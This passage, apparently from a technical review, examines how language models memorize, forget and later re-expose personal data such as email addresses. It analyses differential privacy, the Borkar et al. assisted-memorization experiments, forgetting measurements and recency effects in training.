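The final model satisfies the same inequality with the same ε and δ. If F makes random choices, such as the order of its training examples, the argument holds for each possible set of choices and therefore for their average. Later stages, however many, cannot reveal more about the record than the bound allows. If a later stage does train on the record again, it needs its own guarantee, and the values of ε add up.

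A failed extraction test shows only that certain prompts did not draw a string out of one checkpoint. The correct digit may have ranked second at a single position, and an update on unrelated data could move it to first. Researchers have observed strings becoming extractable in this way and call it assisted memorization.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers only the records used in the training stage where it is applied. Google pre-trained VaultGemma, one of the four models in the audit, with differential privacy, but this did not protect the secrets that Noor and colleagues added during ordinary fine-tuning. They extracted 45.8% of the secrets that appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data.

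### What differential privacy costs, and whom it protects

The noise that hides individual records also makes the task harder to learn. In the audit, private training lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 2B. Separately tuned settings made the drop smaller for some models. In the TRAP experiments, private training reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model only when it also removed most of the gains from fine-tuning.

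The hospital study found a smaller loss of quality on the discharge summaries, where the score fell from 0.719 to 0.701. Private training there reduced the average number of names in the easier test from 46 to 27. On the synthetic financial documents, it barely reduced the number of names the model produced, from 3,601 to 3,563, while accuracy fell from 87% to 75%. The original model had already produced 3,402 of those names before fine-tuning. Differential privacy limits what a record adds to a model, but it cannot remove what the model would have produced anyway. The researchers got more consistent results from preference training and unlearning after fine-tuning.

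A more basic limit is that ordinary DP-SGD protects single training examples, while one patient may appear in many letters. If a person's details occur in k examples, the guarantee for all of them together has an ε of k times the original value, and δ grows as well. With an original ε of 5, going from one example to two raises the factor e^ε from 148 to about 22,000. With fifty examples, the factor is so large that the inequality gives no meaningful protection. The complete absence of extraction at fifty copies in the audit is therefore an experimental result, with the same standing as any other failed extraction test.

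Developers can instead use user-level differential privacy, which defines the unit as all the records belonging to one person. They must then know which records belong to whom, and the hospital data lacked that information. Even then, the guarantee protects the person who contributed the records, not other people mentioned in them. For example, an employee's phone number may appear in the mail of forty colleagues.

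## One fine-tuning run followed checkpoint by checkpoint

Mireshghallah and colleagues, like Slack and Al Moubayed, tested their models after every epoch, mainly to see how the total amount of memorized text grew. That total can stay steady even when much of the memorized text changes, because one person's email address may stop being extractable while another's becomes extractable. Borkar and colleagues therefore followed individual email addresses through whole fine-tuning runs.

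### How the experiment worked

The main dataset was WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Borkar and colleagues inserted Enron email addresses into every passage, using each address only once, then joined the passages and cut the result into blocks of 128 tokens. For a second dataset of the same length, they inserted addresses into congressional hearings from the Pile of Law, a collection of legal text. In both datasets the addresses are unrelated to the surrounding text, so the preceding words are little help in guessing them.

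Most of the results come from GPT-2 XL, which was trained on both datasets. The WikiText experiments also used Gemma 2B, Llama 3 8B and the three smaller GPT-2 models (124, 355 and 774 million weights). Each experiment was run five times, with a new data order and new random settings each time.

Each run lasted three epochs, with addresses appearing at a constant rate throughout. The learning rate rose from zero to 0.00002 over the first 500 updates and then fell linearly back to zero. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every 10% of an epoch, or 30 in all. WikiText-2 has about two million words and each update covered eight blocks, or 1,024 tokens, so consecutive checkpoints were at least about 200 updates apart.

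At the checkpoints they ran their web-snippet test with 25,000 prompts and greedy decoding.

### Four labels for an address

Borkar and colleagues sort addresses by when they become extractable:

- **Immediate:** the address is extractable at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it.
- **Retained:** it was extractable at the previous checkpoint and still is.
- **Forgotten:** it was extractable at the previous checkpoint and no longer is.
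- **Assisted:** it was not extractable at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, but becomes extractable at a later one.

An assisted address can afterwards be retained or forgotten like any other. The researchers call it "assisted" because they think later training on similar text brings the address out, but they assign the label based only on timing.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on five addresses, A through E, and tests it at four checkpoints. The model trains on A, B, C and E before checkpoint 1, and on D between checkpoints 1 and 2.

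| Address | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extracted (immediate) | Extracted (retained) | Extracted (retained) | Extracted (retained) |
| B | Extracted (immediate) | Forgotten | Not extracted | Not extracted |
| C | Not extracted | Not extracted | Extracted (assisted) | Extracted (retained) |
| D | Not yet seen | Extracted (immediate) | Forgotten | Extracted (returned) |
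| E | Not extracted | Not extracted | Not extracted | Not extracted |
| Total extracted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

D drops out between checkpoints 2 and 3 and C takes its place, so the two checkpoints have only A in common, even though the total doesn't change until checkpoint 4. A test of checkpoint 4 alone would find A, C and D but miss B, which anyone with a copy of checkpoint 1 could have extracted.

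D's classification at checkpoint 4 depends on the definition of assisted memorization. In their text, Borkar and colleagues limit the term to addresses that were not memorized at the first opportunity, which excludes D. Their summary table includes D because it counts any address that was not extracted at one checkpoint but was extracted at the next. The example therefore contains one assisted address under the text's definition and two under the table's.

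### What happened over the runs

Immediate memorization occurred mostly near the beginning of training, especially in the larger models. Borkar and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize faster. The falling learning rate may also have contributed, because later exposures change the weights less.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how the effect of a single exposure depends on when it occurs in training. They repeated the last stage of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, after swapping 7,814 documents of their own into the data. The control was the developer's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the swapped documents. They then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to documents included only once in the new run. A document added in the first 4,000 updates became about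 9% more probable per token at the next checkpoint. One added after update 20,000, when the learning rate was close to its final value of zero, gained only about 2%. The researchers attribute the decline to the learning rate, although they could not separate its effect from that of the document's position in the data.

The falling learning rate can explain only part of the pattern in the email experiment. If one schedule covered all three epochs, the rate was still about 70% of its peak when the first epoch ended. A low rate therefore explains why immediate memorization was rare in the third epoch better than it explains a drop within the first.

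Later in training, assisted memorization overtook immediate memorization, with a mean rate of 0.03 against 0.01. Borkar and colleagues give no unit for these rates, but their chart shows percentages of addresses extracted. Over 30 checkpoints and five runs, they found only 177 assisted addresses, or about 35 per run.

Forgetting continued throughout training, and some forgotten addresses later became extractable again. One chart shows the overlap between the addresses extracted at ten successive checkpoints. Of those extracted at the 10% checkpoint, a fifth were also extracted at 40%, none at 50%, a fifth again at 60% and 70%, and none after that. Of those extracted at the 20% checkpoint, only 7% were extracted at the 80% checkpoint, but 30% were extracted at each of the 90% and 100% checkpoints. Even the neighbouring 90% and 100% checkpoints shared only 61% to 64% of their addresses, depending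 on which is used as the base.

The labels on this chart match those of the first epoch. If the chart covers only that epoch, the model had trained on each address just once, so a second exposure cannot explain the returns. Borkar and colleagues attribute the returns to later training text that shares n-grams with the address.

They also compared how often the model forgot addresses of each type:

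| Model and data | Assisted addresses forgotten | Immediate addresses forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, WikiText | 15.54% | 12.08% |
| GPT-2 XL, Pile of Law | 21.06% | 16.05% |
| Gemma 2B, WikiText | 20.69% | 18.05% |
| Llama 3 8B, WikiText | 16.7% | 14.52% |

The researchers see no notable difference between the two columns, but the assisted rate is 2 to 5 percentage points higher in all four rows. Without margins of error, a small real difference remains possible. An assisted address may also be barely extractable when it first appears, which would make it easier to lose.

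These rates are hard to reconcile with the overlap chart, in which more than a third of the addresses extracted at the 90% checkpoint were missing at 100%. The rates cover all three epochs, so forgetting may have slowed as the learning rate approached zero. Borkar and colleagues also do not explain how they averaged the rates, so the two results may have been calculated on different bases.

Assisted memorization was less prominent in the smaller GPT-2 models, but the total amount of extraction differed far more between models. In the first epoch, the charts for all the models go up to between 0.1% and 0.2% of addresses. By the third epoch, they still go up to only around 0.1% to 0.15% for the GPT-2 models on WikiText, but they reach 1.5% for Gemma 2B and about 20% for Llama 3 8B. Extraction from Llama 3 8B therefore grew roughly a hundredfold over two more passes through the same addresses.

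### One occurrence in the data, three exposures in training

Borkar and colleagues stress that each address occurs exactly once in the data, but a model that trains for three epochs trains on each address three times. No address is new in the second and third epochs, so on a strict reading of the definition, immediate memorization can occur only in the first. The researchers do not explain how they labelled an address that became extractable after the model had trained on it a second or third time.

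They must have counted some addresses as immediate after a repeat exposure, which the strict reading rules out. One chart gives the ratio of assisted to immediate memorization through all three epochs, with a note that some models had no immediate memorization at specific checkpoints. On the strict reading, the ratio could not be calculated at any checkpoint after the first epoch.

In *Assisted-Memorization*, the public code for the study, Borkar explains that the training program saves the data the model saw in each interval, sorted by epoch, and that a separate script assigns the labels. This fits a rule that labels a newly extractable address as immediate if the model trained on it since the previous checkpoint, and as assisted otherwise. Under this rule, address D in the example would be assisted at checkpoint 4.

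If that is the rule, an assisted address from the third epoch may have had two or three exposures before it appeared. Banaei and colleagues found that a document's gain in log-probability grew almost in proportion to the number of times the model trained on it, from 1 to 32. An address that the model has trained on twice may therefore need very little help from other text to become extractable. The first epoch gives the clearest evidence that an address can surface long after a single exposure.

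The rule also affects the comparison between 0.03 and 0.01. In the second and third epochs, each interval contains a tenth of the addresses, and only those can count as immediate. The other nine-tenths can count only as assisted. Dividing each rate by the share of addresses eligible for it gives

immediate: 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1

assisted: 0.03 / 0.9 ≈ 0.033.

An address that the model has just trained on is about three times as likely to become extractable as one it trained on earlier. Assisted memorization is the more common kind late in training because far more addresses are eligible for it. The total still matters to a company checking its model, because most of the people at risk at any checkpoint are those whose data the model did not see recently.

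### An address the prompts did not reach

The test can also make an address the model memorized earlier look newly memorized. A web snippet has no connection with any particular address, so an address appears only if the model's continuation happens to reach it. In the sample outputs, this can happen quite indirectly. After a snippet containing a get-well message, GPT-2 XL produced an address at amazon.com and then a story about the death of a baby. After some sports scores, it wrote a baseball player's biography with a US Chamber of Commerce address in the middle.

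Under greedy decoding, one different token near the start can change everything that follows. An address can therefore appear or disappear because the text generated before it has changed, even if its probability after its true training prefix has stayed the same. Suppose the model memorized address C as soon as it trained on it, but none of the 25,000 snippets led the model to generate C at checkpoints 1 and 2. If the generated wording changed by checkpoint 3 and one snippet then produced C, C would count as assisted. Similarly, an address the model still memorized would look forgotten if the wording changed so that no snippet produced it anymore.

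Borkar and colleagues trained a GPT-2 XL model for three epochs on the full set of addresses. Greedy decoding extracted 24 addresses from it, and top-k sampling with the same prompts extracted 283. Some of the additional addresses may be lucky guesses, but the model had probably memorized many that greedy decoding missed. A small change in the weights could make greedy decoding produce one of these at the next checkpoint, where it would count as newly memorized.

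Guessing could inflate the assisted count too, since fine-tuning teaches the model the usual address formats. The published samples include addresses that were not in the training data. If a guessed address matches one from an earlier interval, the test counts it as assisted.

Halfway through the first epoch, the model has not yet trained on half of the addresses, so any of these it produces must be guesses. Counting them would show how many of the other hits to expect by chance, but Borkar and colleagues do not report this count.

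### What happens between checkpoints

Checkpoints are at least 200 updates apart, so "immediate" covers a range of delays. An address the model trains on just before a checkpoint is tested almost at once, but one it trains on just after a checkpoint isn't tested until about 200 updates later, when it may no longer be extractable. The immediate count can therefore miss addresses that were extractable only briefly.

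Some of those will be counted as assisted. If C was extractable right after the model trained on it but was lost before checkpoint 1, its appearance at checkpoint 3 is a return, yet its record is the same as that of an address the model had never output. More frequent checkpoints would move some addresses from assisted to immediate, but we can't tell how many from the published results.

Banaei and colleagues faced the same problem with checkpoints 1,000 updates apart. Their first measurement came an average of 495 updates after the model trained on a document, so they missed the true peak. The model retained 68% of the measured peak between 1,000 and 2,000 updates after the exposure, and 19% between 12,000 and 16,000 updates after it. They treat these figures as upper limits on retention because the true peak was higher.

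Their method does avoid the problem that a prompt could miss a document, because they calculated the probability of every document at every checkpoint and subtracted the control model's result. The difference stayed close to zero until the model trained on a document, then jumped and declined. This is good evidence that a single exposure leaves a trace that fades, but the documents were mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts, and a rise in average probability does not mean that anyone could extract the text.

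The checkpoints tested in the email experiment are widely spaced mainly because each test generates so much text. One test produces up to 6.4 million tokens (25,000 outputs of 256 tokens each), and testing 30 checkpoints in each of five runs produces up to 960 million. When Borkar and colleagues later needed to know exactly when certain addresses had become extractable, they searched between checkpoints by repeatedly halving the interval, running the full test each time. Measuring the probability the model gives each address after its true training prefix would require no generated text. A developer who holds the training data could do that much more often and see whether an address that seems to appear suddenly had been becoming more probable for some time.

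## Why models forget personal data they had memorized

Borkar and colleagues counted an address as forgotten when prompting the model with their web snippets no longer produced it. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines forgetting by whether an attacker can still find evidence of the record. A training procedure (A, α, k)-forgets a record if, k steps (weight updates) after it last used that record, a privacy attack A has a success rate of at most α.

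Suppose A is a membership inference attack that guesses whether a model trained on a patient's letter. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the success threshold α could be 50%. The model has forgotten the letter after k steps if the attack is then right no more than half the time. A letter that the model never memorized counts as forgotten at k = 0. The result depends on the attack, since a better one might still detect the letter. Differential privacy is stricter because it limits every possible attack from k = 0 onwards.

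Older research on "catastrophic forgetting" measures how far a model's accuracy on one task drops after it trains on another, but accuracy is a poor guide to privacy. Jagielski and colleagues inserted hard-to-classify images ten times into an image classifier's training. After 20,000 further steps, accuracy on those images had stopped falling, which would normally suggest complete forgetting. Yet when an attack tried to identify training images, about 70% of those it flagged were correct, compared with 50% by chance.

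### Planting records and then leaving them out

To measure forgetting, the researchers train two models and include a small set of planted records in the training data of only one. Both models then continue training on the same ordinary data, and the researchers repeat the attack as training goes on. They want to know how slow forgetting can be, so they choose planted records that a model can learn only by memorizing them.

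The researchers use two designs. In POISON, the training set includes the planted records from the start, and the researchers remove them after a set number of steps. This resembles training a model repeatedly on sensitive data and then fine-tuning it on other data. In INJECT, the model trains on the planted records at a single chosen step. This resembles one pass through a very large dataset, where a record's position matters.

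The clearest result came from using the removal design on a speech recognition model. The researchers added spoken canaries, repeated 20 times, to the training data and removed them after 50,000 steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never trained on.

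Researchers injected sequences of random tokens into the training of a language model with 110 million weights, with up to 100 copies of each in one batch. The sequences' exposure fell from 2 to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps. But an exposure of 2 only places a secret a quarter of the way down the list of candidates, so the model had barely memorized these sequences. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how long a language model keeps a string that an attacker could extract.

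### What makes a record fade more slowly

Models forget repeated records more slowly. In the image classifier, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for images injected ten times, but was already below 70% after 200 steps for images injected once. The classifier also forgot images more slowly if they were still hard for a fully trained model. A random phone number is probably more like these hard images, since nothing else in the data helps to predict it.

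The learning rate affects forgetting mainly when it changes during training. When the researchers cut the image classifier's rate tenfold at epoch 60, the model forgot images injected just before the cut much more slowly, because their update was ten times as large as the updates that followed. Raising or lowering the rate for the whole run made little difference, presumably because it strengthens or weakens the injected image's update and the later ones alike. The researchers tested the learning rate only on the image classifier, where model size also had little effect. However, *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger language models tend to forget less.

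Many language models are trained with a learning rate that falls gradually, which can hide forgetting from anyone who tests only the final model. In the OLMo 2 1B experiment, Banaei and colleagues found that documents added in the first 4,000 updates kept 21% of their peak gain in probability, while those added after update 20,000 kept 82%. But the early documents' peak gain was almost four times as large, so both groups finished at about the same level, with each token roughly 1.8% more probable than in the control model. Someone who compared the two groups only at the end would have concluded that the model forgot nothing.

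Those checkpoints were too far apart to show what happens right after an exposure. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, presents a finer measurement by Jing Huang, who injected a single string into the training of OLMo 2 7B. The model's loss on the string fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 over 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175, so most of the improvement remained. The loss took 25 steps to reach its low point because the optimizer's momentum spreads the effect of each update over later steps.

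### How randomness hides a record

Jagielski and colleagues propose that models forget because training contains randomness that the attacker does not know. They explain this with a much simpler model, a single estimate θ of the average of many records. Training on a record x changes the estimate to

θ − 2η(θ − x) = (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx,

where η is the learning rate, between 0 and 1/2. The record enters the estimate with weight 2η, and each later step multiplies that weight by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.05, the weight starts at 0.1 and shrinks to about 0.0005 after 50 steps. It never reaches zero.

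An observer who knows the starting point, all the other records and their order can tell whether a record was used by running the training with and without it and checking which result matches the real model. The two results always differ, because applying the same update to two different estimates leaves them different. The researchers confirmed this on a small image classifier that trained on its data in a fixed order. By replaying the training, they could tell with 97% accuracy whether it had used certain images in epoch 5, even after 95 epochs. They attributed the errors to tiny unpredictable differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic. Without the replay, the attack steadily lost accuracy.

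An observer who does not know which records came later cannot make this comparison, because the unknown records also move the estimate. To measure how well they hide the planted one, Jagielski and colleagues compare two runs. One run begins with a step on a record v and the other with a step on its opposite, −v. Each then takes k steps on records drawn at random from a normal distribution with covariance Σ, which describes how widely the data spreads in each direction. They prove that

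Rényi divergence of order α ≤ (2α/k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

Rényi divergence measures how easily an observer can tell two probability distributions apart, and it is zero when they are identical. α is a setting of this measure, not the attack's success rate. The term vᵀΣ⁻¹v is the squared size of the record relative to the spread of the data. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of later steps and grows with the square of the record's relative size.

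If v is three standard deviations long, then vᵀΣ⁻¹v is 9. For α = 2, the limit is 36/k, or 0.36 after 100 steps and 0.0036 after 10,000. A record twice as large needs four times as many steps to reach the same limit, which fits the finding that unusual records fade more slowly. The researchers also say that forgetting never happens when vᵀΣ⁻¹v is zero, but this looks like a mistake, since the limit is then zero and no observer could tell the runs apart.

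### What the bound leaves out

The bound has to hold for any fixed learning rate in its range, so it is often very loose. With η = 0.05, the exact formula in the proof gives a divergence of about 0.0002 after 50 steps for the same record, while the bound gives 0.72.

A more serious problem is that real fine-tuning violates the bound's assumptions of a constant learning rate and an endless supply of fresh records. Fine-tuning reuses a small dataset and usually lowers the learning rate, η, towards zero. As η approaches zero, 1 − 2η approaches one, so later steps hardly shrink an earlier record's weight and add little randomness to hide it. Jagielski and colleagues offer the bound as intuition, because nobody can check that real data follows a normal distribution.

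Averaging is also a convex problem, so training moves toward the same lowest point of the loss wherever it starts. A neural network's loss has many low points, and a single record may affect which one training reaches. The researchers showed this kind of effect with k-means, a method that sorts data into a fixed number of groups, by using it to sort three clusters into two groups. One outlier in the early data determined which neighbour the middle cluster was grouped with, and adding 300 more data points did not change the grouping. An attack could detect with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been present.

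*It's Our Loss* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about differential privacy. Earlier theorems gave stronger privacy guarantees when a developer releases only the final model, but they covered only restricted kinds of loss, such as convex ones. The paper constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model alone leaks as much as the theory allows when a developer releases every intermediate checkpoint as well. Ordinary language models may leak far less than this worst case, but no general theorem guarantees that they forget.

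In the OLMo 2 1B experiment, Banaei and colleagues could rank a document from the training data above an unseen one 76.7% of the time with a control that had used the same order, and 74.5% of the time with one that had used a different order. Not knowing the order therefore protected the documents very little.

Much more of the uncertainty came from the other documents in the run. Training on the thousands of swapped-in documents made similar documents more probable, even ones the model had never trained on. Unseen scientific papers became about 4.3% more probable per token, which is more than the average effect of training on a particular paper. The bound also covers this uncertainty, because its random draws determine both which records follow and their order.

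### Overwriting by other data

Randomness explains why an observer loses track of a record, but not why a model stops reproducing one string and keeps another. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied this in the Pythia models by splitting the effect of an update on a sequence's loss into three factors: the size of the update, the sensitivity of the loss to changes in the weights, and alignment. An update with positive alignment makes the sequence more probable, and one with negative alignment makes it less probable. If alignment is zero, the sequence's probability doesn't change, however large the update is.

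Through most of training, updates from other data were negatively aligned with memorized sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data. These updates kept partly overwriting the sequences, and further copies repaired the damage. The alignment was close to zero for memorized sequences with five or fewer copies, so the model could keep them without repair. The researchers conclude that rare memorized sequences occupy directions in the weights that other training seldom disturbs.

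If that holds for personal data, a phone number that occurs once could last a long time. But Eichin and colleagues picked sequences that the final models could still reproduce, so their sample excluded any rare sequence that other data had erased. They also had only 32 sequences per group and simulated the updates at saved checkpoints, without the optimizer's momentum. Sequences that the model had not memorized also showed near-zero alignment, so a lack of interference cannot by itself explain why a string is memorized.

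The result does not necessarily contradict the earlier experiments, in which repeated records faded more slowly. A repeated record starts at a much higher level of memorization, so it can lose more and still take longer to fall to chance level.

### Data seen last

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of timing. They trained models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and inserted book passages, court cases, invented biographies and other texts up to 256 times each. The biographies contained details such as birthdays and email addresses. In some runs, they inserted the texts only during one quarter of training. They chose at random how many times to insert each text, including zero, so they could compare inserted texts with similar ones the model had never trained on.

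When all the copies of a text were inserted in the first quarter of training, the researchers' tests found no memorization of it in the final model. Inserting them in the last quarter made more of the text extractable than spreading the same copies over the whole run. For texts inserted 256 times, checkpoints every 2,000 steps showed that memorization rose while copies were being inserted, peaked when the insertions stopped, and then declined.

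*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) found the same recency effect in OLMo-2 13B, a larger model that its developer had trained for general use. Data from the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training, was significantly more extractable than earlier data, although the model had trained on it fewer times. The learning rate falls during a cooldown and the data mix usually changes, so recency may not be the only cause.

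The same analysis covers merging, in which developers average the weights of several models. The merged OLMo models' loss suggested less overfitting, but prompts with true training prefixes often extracted more from them than from any of the original models. *Cheap Forgetting* reports the opposite effect in a Llama 3.2 1B model fine-tuned on 100 planted 16-digit numbers. Averaging it equally with the original Llama cut extraction from 97% to 0%. The results may differ because the original Llama had never trained on the numbers, whereas the merged OLMo models had probably all trained on much the same text.

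Recency explains only part of the forgetting. *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* (Leybzon and Kervadec, 2024) found high memorization rates both early and at the very end of training, and the strings memorized early were the most likely to last. *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* (Panwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) followed models over several epochs and concluded that patterns in the data matter more than how recently the model trained on a sequence. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training. But strings memorized early may last because they are easy or frequent, rather than because of when the model memorized them. Hubble's controlled insertions avoid that problem, so they are better evidence about the effect of timing.

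Wei and colleagues advise developers to place sensitive data early in training. This is hard to do when fine-tuning on hospital letters, because fine-tuning comes after pre-training. Training for several epochs makes it harder, since the last epoch repeats every record. By the end of the three-epoch email experiment, the model had trained on every address within the last few thousand updates, fewer than the 10,000 steps over which Jagielski and colleagues saw exposure collapse. The forgetting that Borkar and colleagues observed must therefore have happened over short gaps, and some of it may only be apparent, because their prompts may have failed to extract addresses the model had still memorized.

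### Three meanings of "forgotten"

In the weakest sense, a string is forgotten when the model does not output it, which depends on the prompt. The Hubble models could complete an invented person's identification number when given the rest of the biography, but not when given only the name. Exact-match tests also miss weaker memorization. For one group of Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-weight model gave noticeably higher probability to passages inserted four times, but the share it reproduced exactly rose only at 16 copies. A string can also be latent, meaning that small changes to the weights or later training would bring it out.

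In a stronger sense, a model has forgotten a record only if nobody can detect that it trained on it. This can be true of a single record but not of a collection. Using the closest possible control model and allowing 1% false alarms, Banaei and colleagues identified only 3.8% of the documents added once. But with 13 documents, each paired with a similar unseen one, they had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the group. An investigator might therefore be unable to show that a model trained on one patient's letter, but able to show that it trained on the hospital's letters.

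Such group effects can survive fine-tuning. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, 2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six of them, the probabilities the fine-tuned model gave to pre-training examples still correlated with the order in which the original model had trained on those examples. The probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

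In the strictest sense, a model has forgotten a record only if its weights are exactly what they would have been without that record. Further training does not normally achieve this, as the replay experiment showed. Even a model that had forgotten an email address in this sense might still guess it from the owner's name and the company's usual format.

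## Why personal data can become extractable later

In the email experiment, some addresses became extractable only after the model had trained further on other text. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to n-gram overlap. For example, a model that trained on john.mccarthy@gmail.com early in a run may start to output it after training on a passage that mentions another McCarthy. Another explanation is latent memorization, in which the model has already memorized the address but does not yet output it. A small change to the weights can then make the model output the address, regardless of which text caused the change.

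A developer would respond differently to each cause. If overlap between old and new training data makes addresses extractable, the developer could remove the names that occur in both from the new data. If almost any update can make them extractable, filtering the new data would help little, and the developer would have to search the model itself for latent strings.

### Repeating the interval with different text

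An assisted address might have become extractable after enough further updates, whatever text the model trained on. To test this, Borkar and colleagues took four assisted addresses. For each one, they repeated the training from the model's first exposure to the address to the point where it had become extractable, this time using text from the same dataset that the model had not yet trained on. They did this seven times per address.

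On average, an address became extractable in 35.7% of the trials (10 of 28), plus or minus 15.9 percentage points. This spread is consistent with the four addresses becoming extractable in one, two, three and four trials. No single batch was necessary, since other text sometimes made an address extractable. The passage of time is also a poor explanation, because most text did not have this effect.

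Four addresses are a small sample of the study's 177 assisted addresses. Even if the 28 trials were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 54%.

A rate near one in three is very high for this experiment. At any checkpoint, 25,000 prompts extracted no more than about 0.2% of the addresses from GPT-2 XL, so retraining on fresh text would hardly ever make a randomly chosen address extractable. These four must have been close to extractable before the retraining began. The fresh text was full of Enron addresses, and the researchers do not report how much of it overlapped with the four addresses in each trial, so it is unclear whether overlap distinguished the successful trials from the failed ones.

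### Removing the overlapping text

A second experiment tested overlap directly. For each checkpoint with assisted addresses, Borkar and colleagues built a filter from the names in those addresses, assuming common formats such as firstname.lastname. They removed every matching text from the training data used since the previous checkpoint, then retrained the model from that checkpoint on the rest. Only 10 of the 177 assisted addresses were still extractable afterwards.

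The researchers describe no control in which they removed the same amount of unrelated text. Some addresses would probably have disappeared in that control too, since changing the text kept the four addresses from surfacing in most of the earlier trials. If 35.7% of the 177 addresses had survived, 63 would have remained, or about 37 at the low estimate of 21%. Only 10 remained, even though the filter left part of the original text in place and the earlier trials replaced all of it. Overlap therefore probably contributed, although this estimate depends on just four addresses.

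The filter may also have removed a lot of text, because a filter for "john" matches prose about any John and the address of everyone called John. The retrained models may therefore have had noticeably fewer updates. If an address itself occurred again in the interval, the filter would have deleted that copy, so its disappearance would be expected. The labelling rule that the public code suggests would exclude such cases. An address could also disappear simply because the web-snippet prompts no longer led to it. Measuring the address's probability after its true training prefix, and comparing a run with overlapping text removed to one with unrelated text removed, would avoid most of these problems.

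### Predicting which addresses surface

Many email addresses share a first name, and Borkar and colleagues studied why a model might start to output john.mccarthy@gmail.com and not john.williams@gmail.com. They trained a logistic regression model, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, to distinguish 192 assisted addresses from 886 addresses that had the same first names but never became extractable. They do not explain why this experiment has 15 more assisted addresses than the removal experiment.

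The features count how often parts of an address occur in other training text. The researchers divided each feature by its largest value, so the weights are roughly comparable. A positive weight means a higher count makes the classifier more likely to label an address as assisted.

| Feature | Weight, text from before the interval | Weight, text from the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 2-grams | −0.599 | 7.029 |
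| Shared 3-grams | −0.651 | 0.887 |
| Shared 4-grams | −2.327 | 0.682 |
| Occurrences of the last name | 1.235 | 0.900 |

A ninth feature, the number of times the address's domain had occurred up to that checkpoint, had a weight of 1.683. The 2-grams in newly seen text have by far the largest weight. The weights show that the classifier relies on recent overlap, but they are weak evidence that pairs of tokens matter more than longer runs, because the features are not independent. Every shared 4-gram contains two shared 3-grams and three shared 2-grams. The negative weights in the middle column may reflect addresses that had already overlapped with a lot of text without being extracted, so a little more overlap was unlikely to make them extractable.

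Of the addresses the classifier labelled as assisted, 93.7% really were (its precision), and it found 87.4% of all the assisted addresses (its recall). The researchers kept three unextracted addresses for each assisted one in this test, so the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the unextracted addresses. If a company had 10,000 addresses in its data and 35 of them were going to surface later, a classifier with the same error rates would flag about 31 of the 35 and about 195 others, and its precision would fall to about 14%. The classifier helps to explain which of several similar addresses surfaces, but a company could not rely on it as a warning system.

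For an assisted address, "newly seen" text is the text from the interval in which the address surfaced. An address that never surfaced has no such interval, and the researchers do not say which one they used instead. If they chose intervals differently for the two groups, that could explain part of the difference in overlap.

### Near-copies as partial repetitions

Better-controlled evidence indicates that overlapping text can strengthen memorization. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) further pre-trained four models on data containing 100-token canaries and altered copies of them. They measured how well a membership inference attack could detect each canary, then worked out how many exact copies would have made the attack equally successful.

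A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. When the researchers cut a canary into 20-token runs and scattered them through GPT-Neo 1.3B's training data, a full set of runs counted for 0.48 of a copy. Copies whose replacement tokens preserved the meaning counted for only slightly more than copies with random replacements, so shared tokens matter much more than shared meaning. Altered copies raised the risk of extraction about as much as they raised the attack's success.

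This makes the overlap explanation plausible, since an email address may share its first name with one colleague's address and its domain with hundreds of others. But the canaries were about ten times as long as a typical address. Shilov and colleagues also measured the combined effect of all the copies at the end of training, and did not test whether a near-copy could make a canary from earlier in training extractable.

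### Following single strings through pre-training

*Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for latent memorization. The study examined pre-training using saved checkpoints of Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, two open models whose developers also published the training data in training order.

The researchers considered exact matching too strict, because one wrong token can make a memorized passage look forgotten. They prompted each model with 32 tokens of a training passage, let it generate 64 more by greedy decoding, and calculated the edit distance from the true continuation, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 64 means that almost nothing matches. If the model adds one extra word at the start and then continues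 correctly, every later token is out of place, but the distance is only 2, because the fix takes one deletion at the start and one insertion at the end.

The researchers wanted strings that resembled sensitive data, so they looked for complex text that occurred only once. To measure complexity, they compressed each string with zlib, a common compression program, and divided the compressed length by the original length. They kept strings with a ratio above 0.8, which excludes repeated patterns and number sequences. They used deduplicated versions of the training data and, as a further check, excluded any string that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example.

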